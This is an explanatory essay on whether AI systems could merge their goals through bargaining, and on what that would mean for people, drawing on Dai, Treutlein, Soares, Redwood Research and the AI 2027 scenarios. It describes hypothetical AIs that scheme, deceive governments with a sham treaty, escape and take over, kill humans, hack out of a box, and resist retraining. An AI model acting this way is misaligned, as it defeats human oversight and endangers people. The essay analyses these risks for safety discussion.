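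Oesterheld argues that everyone should maximise the same weighted sum of everyone's values in order to collect all the gains from cooperation. Suppose two cooperators repeatedly choose between gaining 10 themselves and giving the other 11. If both value their own gains a fifth more than the other's, each gets 10 every time when they could each have got 11. A smaller bias wastes gains in the same way when the two amounts are closer together. A commenter on *acausal normalcy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concluded that one's own values should then guide one's actions very little, since they are one sample among countless others. Each cooperator would give up nearly all control over its own surroundings in exchange for a little influence everywhere.

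Oesterheld rejects simply scaling every utility function from 0 to 1 and adding them up. A millionaire who merged with a beggar on those terms would spend half her fortune on the beggar's wishes and get little back, so she would refuse. He prefers weights that give everyone the same expected gain, perhaps adjusted for the resources each contributes.

He also thinks the parties should fix the weights before they learn their own positions. In his example, one agent likes strawberry cake twice as much as vanilla, and the other has the opposite tastes. Tomorrow each can either take a cake or send the other agent a cake that is 20 per cent larger, but they don't yet know which flavour the cakes will be. If an agent scores its favourite flavour at 2 and the other at 1, and both flavours are equally likely, the options compare as follows.

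| What they agree to do | Each agent's expected score today |
|---|---|
| Each keeps its own cake | 1.5 |
| Each sends cake to the other | 1.8 |
| All the cake goes to whoever prefers the flavour | 2.2 |

The last plan is best for both today, but tomorrow one of them will get nothing and want to back out. Species that had not yet met could make a similar agreement on whether to use halving or counting. If all orders of meeting were equally likely, each of eleven species would expect a share of 1/11 under either rule. Under halving, the share a species actually got would depend on the order, so species that dislike gambling would choose counting.

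Oesterheld acknowledges that many of his arguments assume perfectly correlated decisions and that he has not formally shown that a single shared sum is best. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, later proved that cooperators must all maximise the same weighted sum of their utilities to achieve all the available shared gains. But Treutlein argues against setting the weights by any standard rescaling of utilities, since this can leave some parties worse off than they would be with no deal, and favours Nash's bargaining rule instead. Nash's rule requires a fallback outcome in case there is no deal, and it is unclear what that outcome is when the parties never negotiate.

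The gains from trade also shrink as the parties become less confident that suitable partners exist, and they disappear if everyone wants the same things. In one of Treutlein's models, halving the probability that a distant agent has the other set of values cuts the gains to roughly a quarter. The drop is smaller if extra resources lose their value faster.

DiGiovanni (2025) argues in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding* that agents' choices are plausibly much more correlated with those of agents who share their values than with those of agents who don't. In Hofstadter's game, giving earns you more money only if your choice to give raises the chance that each other player gives by more than about 13 percentage points, since 19 × $2 × 0.13 is roughly $5. If your choice is strong evidence only about people who already want what you want, the increase may be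 too small for everyone who has something different to offer. This is a serious objection because the whole scheme depends on trade between agents with different values.

Even a compromise that benefits everyone may not last, because some of its members might do better together without the rest. Treutlein shows that this can happen under Nash's rule. It could also happen at the nova, where humans and Superhappies might both prefer to rescue the Babyeater children and drop the clause about eating infants. With three species, only three pairs could break away like this. With eleven, 2,035 groups of two or more, each smaller than the whole, could do so, and a stable compromise must give each of them a reason to stay.

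## Could AI systems merge their goals, and where would that leave people?

Software is easier to rewrite than a brain, so merging may be more practical for AIs than for any of the three species. Dai returned to the subject in *Strategic implications of AIs' ability to coordinate at low cost* (2019), arguing that AIs will probably coordinate far more easily than humans can, and on a larger scale, for instance by combining their utility functions. Dai drew two conclusions from this, both bad for people.

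The economist Robin Hanson compared living alongside vastly more capable robots to choosing a country to retire to. Retirees have few skills to sell, so they mainly need the locals to respect their property rights. Hanson argued that if robots used the same laws with humans as among themselves, humans could live comfortably on their savings. Dai answered that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace among themselves, so trying to make today's legal institutions last into the AI era would probably be futile.

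A commenter drew a similar conclusion from history. European powers fought each other constantly, yet they divided much of the world between them more or less peacefully. A Native American prophet who expected protection from the laws those powers applied to one another would have been disastrously wrong. This comparison goes further than Dai's argument because it suggests that even AIs that never merge, and that keep some laws among themselves, might not extend those laws to people.

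The other conclusion is that a corrigible AI may be unable to merge with one that isn't. Some safety researchers want AIs to be corrigible, which means that humans can shut them down or change how they work. But an AI that wants staples has little reason to hand its future to a joint successor that some company could switch off. If the two can't merge, and merging brings a large advantage, the safer AI will lose out.

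### Is merging really easier for software?

Several readers objected that AIs may have no explicit utility function to combine. An AI could behave as if it were maximising something while its goals were encoded in a neural network, in a form nobody could write down. Dai replied that two AIs could merge without writing their goals down, by isolating the parts of their networks that score outcomes and building a system that maximises a weighted average of the two scores. If an AI's scoring parts were too entangled with the rest of its network to separate, Dai expected AIs with cleaner designs to outcompete it. This holds only if the cleaner designs are nearly as intelligent, and nobody knows whether they would be.

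Another objection was that software may be worse than people at keeping agreements. A human who breaks a contract can't easily hide from the government because they have a body, but a program that can copy itself anywhere in the world could break a promise and disappear. AIs may also differ from one another much more than humans do, which would make it harder for them to predict each other.

The commenters also disagreed about what stops people from cooperating now. One blamed bargaining, citing children who fight over a toy and couples who argue about the dishes. Dai thought enforcement was usually the bigger problem, and gave the example of a war. Suppose everyone knows that country A would have a 90 per cent chance of conquering country B, and that fighting would cost each of them $1 trillion. They could roll a ten-sided die instead and save the money. But if nobody can enforce the result,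 A will invade anyway after losing the roll. B's chance of being conquered then rises to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 99 per cent, so B has no reason to agree to the die.

Dai later said that AIs could merge even without utility functions, by negotiating and jointly building a successor whose values are a compromise between theirs. The nearest human equivalent might be having and raising children together. Dai also expected self-improving AIs to end up with some explicit statement of their values, because this would protect them from drift and manipulation. AIs with simple goals, such as making paperclips, would find both routes easier, which is a disadvantage for anyone whose values are as complicated as human ones.

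One participant in that later discussion doubted that any of this was new. People already merge their utility functions a little when they come to care about friends and colleagues, and they set up firms and institutions that act on a rough blend of their members' wishes. On this view, AIs would merge their goals more thoroughly than people do.

### Reading another AI's goals

Whichever route they take, the parties have to know what each of them wants. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for something like a utility function in language models. They asked a model which of two outcomes it preferred, repeated this for many pairs, and then searched for a set of scores, one for each outcome, that would reproduce the choices. No such scores exist for someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to milk and milk to tea. The researchers concluded that models' values become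 more coherent as the models become more capable, and warned that adjusting outward behaviour may not be enough to steer them.

Later tests of the same kind found similar consistency. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted scores to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, in four subject areas, then used the scores to predict choices left out of the fitting.

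| Subject | Correct predictions, average of seven models |
|---|---|
| Religion | 98.6 per cent |
| Animals | 93.7 per cent |
| Countries | 93.4 per cent |
| Policy | 92.1 per cent |

The lowest-scoring of the 28 combinations of model and subject was right 88.9 per cent of the time, while guessing would be right half the time. But the researchers also found a gap between these scores and what the models did. That gap matters more than the accuracy to an AI deciding whether to merge, because it needs to know what the other AI would do with its share of the universe, and the other's answers to a questionnaire may be a poor guide.

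*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stated preferences, which a model reports when asked, from revealed preferences, which appear in its choices between real tasks. It criticizes an earlier study for claiming to measure revealed preferences when that study only gave the model a more detailed hypothetical. It also cites a 2026 comparison of stated and revealed preferences that found only moderate coherence.

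*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of models' taste in films, cites a finding by Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell that models' scores on cultural values are highly unstable when the format or phrasing of the questions changes. Forcing a model to choose between two options gets an answer from one that would otherwise hedge, but consistent answers to one set of questions don't guarantee consistent answers to another. An AI negotiating over its future would also have a motive to slant its answers.

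There is some evidence that current models resemble one another. *AI Revealed Preferences* cites 2025 research that found strikingly similar outputs across different models and attributed this to training methods that reward consensus. Two AIs with nearly the same goals could merge easily, but they would also have little to fight about. The merger would matter most to people if the AIs shared goals that humans did not.

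### Agreeing on the weights

Even perfect knowledge of both sets of preferences would not settle how much each should count, because Harsanyi's theorem does not specify the weights. An AI that could read its own utility function accurately might find it easier to apply a formal rule such as Nash's, as Dai suggested, but both sides would still have to choose the same rule. Many of the agents that Stastny and colleagues trained failed to do so.

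Fixed weights can also lead a merged AI to pursue the easier goal and ignore the other. A commenter on Dai's post pointed out that the parties cannot fully correct for this in advance, because they may not learn which goal is easier until after they merge. Suppose two AIs give paperclips and staples equal weight, and a year later the merged AI discovers an alloy that doubles the number of staples it can make from a ton of ore. It will then stop making paperclips. The paperclip AI would want protection against this, such as a guaranteed minimum, which would complicate the negotiation.

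### Checking the successor and handing over power

The most detailed public account of how two AIs might complete a merger is *AI 2027*, a forecast written as a story. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published it with Eli Lifland and colleagues in April 2025. Scott Alexander, who had described the values handshake, rewrote their text to make it more readable. The scenario drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but the team wrote that they had set themselves "an impossible task". The scenario can show that the steps of a merger are consistent with each other, but it can't show that AIs will take them.

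In the scenario, an American and a Chinese superintelligence design a new AI together, and it replaces them both. The authors admit that nobody can build such a successor today. Developers can train an AI to follow written principles, but they can't look inside it afterwards to confirm that the training worked. The authors expect this to become easy once someone can align superintelligences, meaning make them pursue the goals their makers intend, because the ability to align an AI to a company's written principles would also make it possible to align one to a treaty.

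They consider the replacement itself trickier, because either side might cheat halfway through. They answer that cheating becomes riskier for the cheater as the work advances. If a country defects when 30 per cent of its chips run the new AI, it has to fight that 30 per cent as well as all of its rival's infrastructure. If each side started with 100 units, the defector would have 70 against 130.

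The early stages are less safe when one side is much stronger. In one version of the story, the American company has about five times as much computing power as its Chinese rival. If strength were proportional to computing power, America would have 500 units to China's 100. It could defect after replacing 10 per cent of its chips and still have 450 units against 150. Its advantage would disappear only once it had replaced 40 per cent, leaving 300 against 300. A cautious weaker party would therefore want the stronger one to start, although in the scenario both sides replace their chips in step.

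This procedure also offers an answer to the worry that software can be copied. A copy of the old AI can hide in a secret data centre, but it needs chips to run on, and the new AI will control most of them and search for the rest. In a sequel, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), however, the AIs need nearly a year to manufacture enough chips that can run only the successor. For the first few months, governments enforce the agreement by shutting down roughly 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power. Data centres come back online gradually from the spring, once factories have produced the first of the new chips and auditors can check that servers are not training AIs.

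### One successor, two different deals

*AI 2027* has two endings, which depend on whether a committee overseeing the American company OpenBrain decides to keep using an AI that may be misaligned. In the "race" ending, OpenBrain keeps using the AI, and in the "slowdown" ending, it shuts the AI down and builds a safer line of models. In both endings, the AIs jointly design a successor called Consensus-1, but they give it different jobs.

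| | Race ending | Slowdown ending |
|---|---|---|
| The negotiators | Two misaligned AIs | Safer-4, an aligned American AI, and DeepCent-2, a misaligned Chinese one |
| Date of the deal | 2029 | July 2028 |
| Consensus-1's purpose | To pursue a compromise between the two AIs' values | To enforce a treaty that divides space between them |
| What governments hear | That it will want both countries to flourish | The White House hears everything, and Beijing hears only a cover story |
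| What happens to people | The AI kills nearly all of them in 2030 | They survive and settle space under a world government that America controls |

The race ending is a true merger of values, and it follows Dai's later answer more closely than his original proposal. The American AI descends from Agent-4, which had conflicting drives and no clear utility function. Agent-4 could not decide which of its preferences were its real goals, so it built a successor, Agent-5, with the single aim of making the world safe for Agent-4. Agent-5 then makes the bargain with the Chinese AI. Consensus-1 is built on a compromise between agents acting for others, and the parties settle the details later.

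The governments in this ending believe they have made the kind of agreement a reader of the novella might hope for, in which a powerful mind wants everyone to do well. The agreement is a sham because only the AIs could check the design. After the killing, the Earth supports bioengineered creatures that are to humans what corgis are to wolves. They sit in offices and approve of whatever they see, which satisfies some of Agent-4's drives.

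The race ending reveals less about whether a merger is good for its members. *AI 2027* says in a note that the Chinese AI's goals also have a place in this future, but it leaves out the details because they did not seem important, so readers can't tell how much either AI gave up.

In the slowdown ending, the two AIs have compatible goals. DeepCent-2 wants to pursue research tasks forever and gather resources among the stars, and cares little about Earth. Safer-4 wants to fill the universe with human colonies. The stronger American side gets most of space, and DeepCent-2 will help overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few per cent more. Neither AI needs to change its values, because neither is much bothered by what the other does in its own territory.

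This outcome also weakens Dai's conclusion about the law. AIs that divide space still need their boundaries enforced, and Consensus-1 enforces them. A commenter on the 2026 sequel, in *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, imagines Consensus-1 keeping each AI within its allotted share and using robotic police against anyone who takes resources illegally. Humans could rely on such a law, as Hanson hoped, provided someone at the negotiations had written a share for humans into it.

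Dai's conclusion about corrigibility holds up better. Consensus-1 has to enforce the treaty over any later order and despite any attempt to retrain it, because otherwise DeepCent-2 could not trust it. So the Americans get their share by accepting an AI they can no longer correct.

### An AI that speaks for people

The slowdown ending suggests that if people cannot bargain with superintelligences themselves, a single aligned AI in the negotiations could do it for them. The 2026 sequel tests this idea under worse conditions. Agent-4 escapes and allies with Deep-1, a Chinese AI later called Deep-2, in what the scenario likens to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work together throughout the Chinese company, so neither can easily betray the other. But the two AIs never seem to merge their goals, since they later take separate shares of space.

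The two AIs then gain control of weapons in many countries and begin developing engineered viruses. They put their chance of taking over the world at only 10 per cent, so they offer a deal to Elara-3, the aligned American AI. Deep-2 gets 50 per cent of space, Agent-4 gets 25 per cent, and Elara-3 looks after the last 25 per cent for the United States and its allies. Elara-3 accepts because it hates the death and destruction a war would bring and prefers a smaller share to the risk of losing everything.

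These terms are very poor for the stronger side. If a failed takeover would have left humans with all of space, Elara-3 gave up a 90 per cent chance of everything for a guaranteed quarter. By Fearon's arithmetic, that trade makes sense only if the human side's losses in a war would have been equivalent to at least 65 per cent of what was at stake. They might have been that large, given the viruses and the threat of nuclear war. But Agent-4 and Deep-2 cared little for Earth, so they could put it at risk without losing much. An AI that shares people's concern for one another also shares their vulnerability to threats, much as the Superhappies' empathy exposed them to blackmail.

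Kokotajlo, commenting on the sequel, found the sequence a little too fast and too optimistic. He thought America might have kept racing and won everything, or a third world war might have broken out. The sequel counts the settlement as a loss of three quarters of humanity's potential. That is right if twice as much space is always worth twice as much, but someone who would be nearly as happy with one galaxy as with a billion has lost almost nothing.

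An AI representative may also represent only some people. Safer-4 describes its aim as worlds populated by Americans and their allies, and DeepCent-2 betrays the Chinese public without hesitation. In the slowdown ending, the committee members who control Safer-4 wonder whether its instructions should balance the interests of all humans, of Americans, or of the members themselves, but they mostly avoid answering the question.

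A representative would also have to translate what people want into a form suitable for bargaining. Some systems already ask a language model to turn a person's description of their tastes into numbers. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether such numbers could come from a single stable utility measured in dollars. The test used offers that paired an item with a price. If a lamp is worth $50 to someone, an offer of it at $30 is worth $20 and an offer at $40 is worth $10, so raising the price by $10 must always lower the offer's value by $10. The paper found that the models' judgments were not consistent. A species' feelings about pain would be harder to turn into numbers than the value of an item like a lamp.

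### Why clever AIs need not be generous

Some people hope that humans would get a share even without a representative. Some theories of rational choice recommend cooperating in a prisoner's dilemma when the other player reasons in the same way, so an AI that followed one might leave humanity a few stars. Soares argued against this in 2022, on the grounds that such an AI cooperates when doing so gets it more of what it wants. It would defect against a rock with "cooperate" written on it, because the rock will cooperate whatever the AI does.

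Soares then imagines that humans have a paperclip-making AI locked in a box and will release it in exchange for half the universe. He thinks it would hack its way past them, but supposes for the sake of argument that it can't. The humans examine its code, judge that there is a 50 per cent chance it will keep its word, and expect to get a quarter of the universe on average. If they think that is better than waiting for the next AI, they let it out. But an AI that planned to cheat would have looked the same to them, so they would have released it too, and it would end up with twice as many paperclips as an honest one. So the humans' willingness to gamble gives the AI no reason to be honest.

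This kind of trade works only if humans can tell an honest AI from a cheat. An honest AI has a reason to make its mind easy to read, but a cheat has an even stronger reason to fake this. Soares adds that humans would also have to specify exactly what they wanted done with their half. He concludes that people who could do all this would know enough to build an AI that wanted good things for them, so they wouldn't need to bargain.

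Other AIs could also undercut the humans. One commenter supposed that a company demanded half the universe from a paperclip AI while a rival company was about to release a staple AI. The paperclip AI could refuse and let the staple AI escape first, on the understanding that it would fill three quarters of the universe with paperclips and the rest with staples. Both AIs would do better than under the humans' terms, and the humans would get nothing. The same commenter thought people might still win small concessions, given the large assumptions that nobody could hack them, that the box confining the AI was perfect and that they could fully understand the AI's mind.

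Yudkowsky summed up his position in the same discussion by saying that advanced agents of this kind coordinate well with each other "and not so with us". The Superhappies are an exception because they care about other species.

### Deals with AIs that cannot yet win

Other researchers want to trade earlier, with AIs too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers*, from June 2025, describes a hypothetical company in March 2028 whose AI has automated software engineering. The company doesn't know whether this AI is scheming (secretly working towards its own goals), and a much more capable model is coming soon. The proposal is to offer the present AI something it wants in return for help preventing a takeover by its successors. The AI has a reason to accept if it expects a more powerful model with different goals to replace it.

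This partly avoids the problem of the AI in the box, because the AI can do its part of the deal first. Humans don't have to predict what a superintelligence will do with half the universe if the AI has already revealed a hidden flaw or shown how a rival model is deceiving them. They still have to check that the help is real. One reply to *Making deals with early schemers* suggests paying an AI something for admitting that it is misaligned and more for compelling evidence, since an admission alone would not convince sceptics.

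According to the same reply, the case for such deals is extremely strong if some schemers get diminishing returns from resources. Suppose an AI has a 20 per cent chance of seizing the whole universe, and would get 90 per cent as much satisfaction from one galaxy. A promise of one galaxy is worth more to it than the attempt if it thinks people are at least 23 per cent likely to keep it. An AI that valued every galaxy equally would need to be offered a fifth of the universe, even if it trusted people completely.

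When the AI delivers first, it has to trust the humans, but it has trouble telling whether they are honest, just as, in the box, humans couldn't tell an honest AI from a cheat. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* explains why. People control an AI's memories and what it sees, so they could stage a generous offer as a test, or make the same false promise to a thousand copies. The piece recommends that developers avoid some kinds of lying to AIs so that AIs would have reason to believe a real offer.

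*A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* is more hopeful about making promises credible, but its author is less than 80 per cent confident that a large and clearly recognisable range of deals will exist that both sides prefer to no deal. The author also thinks people underrate the risks that the AI on the other side would pose to them. Even if both sides wanted a deal, they would have to agree on how to enforce it, how long it should last and what counts as breaking it.

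They would also have to find something the AI wants. *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*, an article in the AI news publication Transformer, raises the question of what that could be. In experiments, models choose between outcomes consistently, but *AI Revealed Preferences* reports that Zhou and Ackerman (2026) found no reliable effect when they tried to use models' preferences to get better work out of them. An AI that ranks one outcome above another but works no harder to bring it about is hard to make a deal with. The schemers these proposals are meant for would presumably be different, since an AI willing to risk discovery for its goals must care about them enough to act.

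People have the most to bargain with while they still control the chips that AI runs on. The *AI 2027* team has since published a scenario of what it thinks should happen, called *AI 2040: Plan A*. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree on a verified ban on runaway improvement of AI by AI. Superintelligence then arrives in 2040, after a decade in which people work on alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. The two governments make their deal with each other before any AI is strong enough to make one without them.
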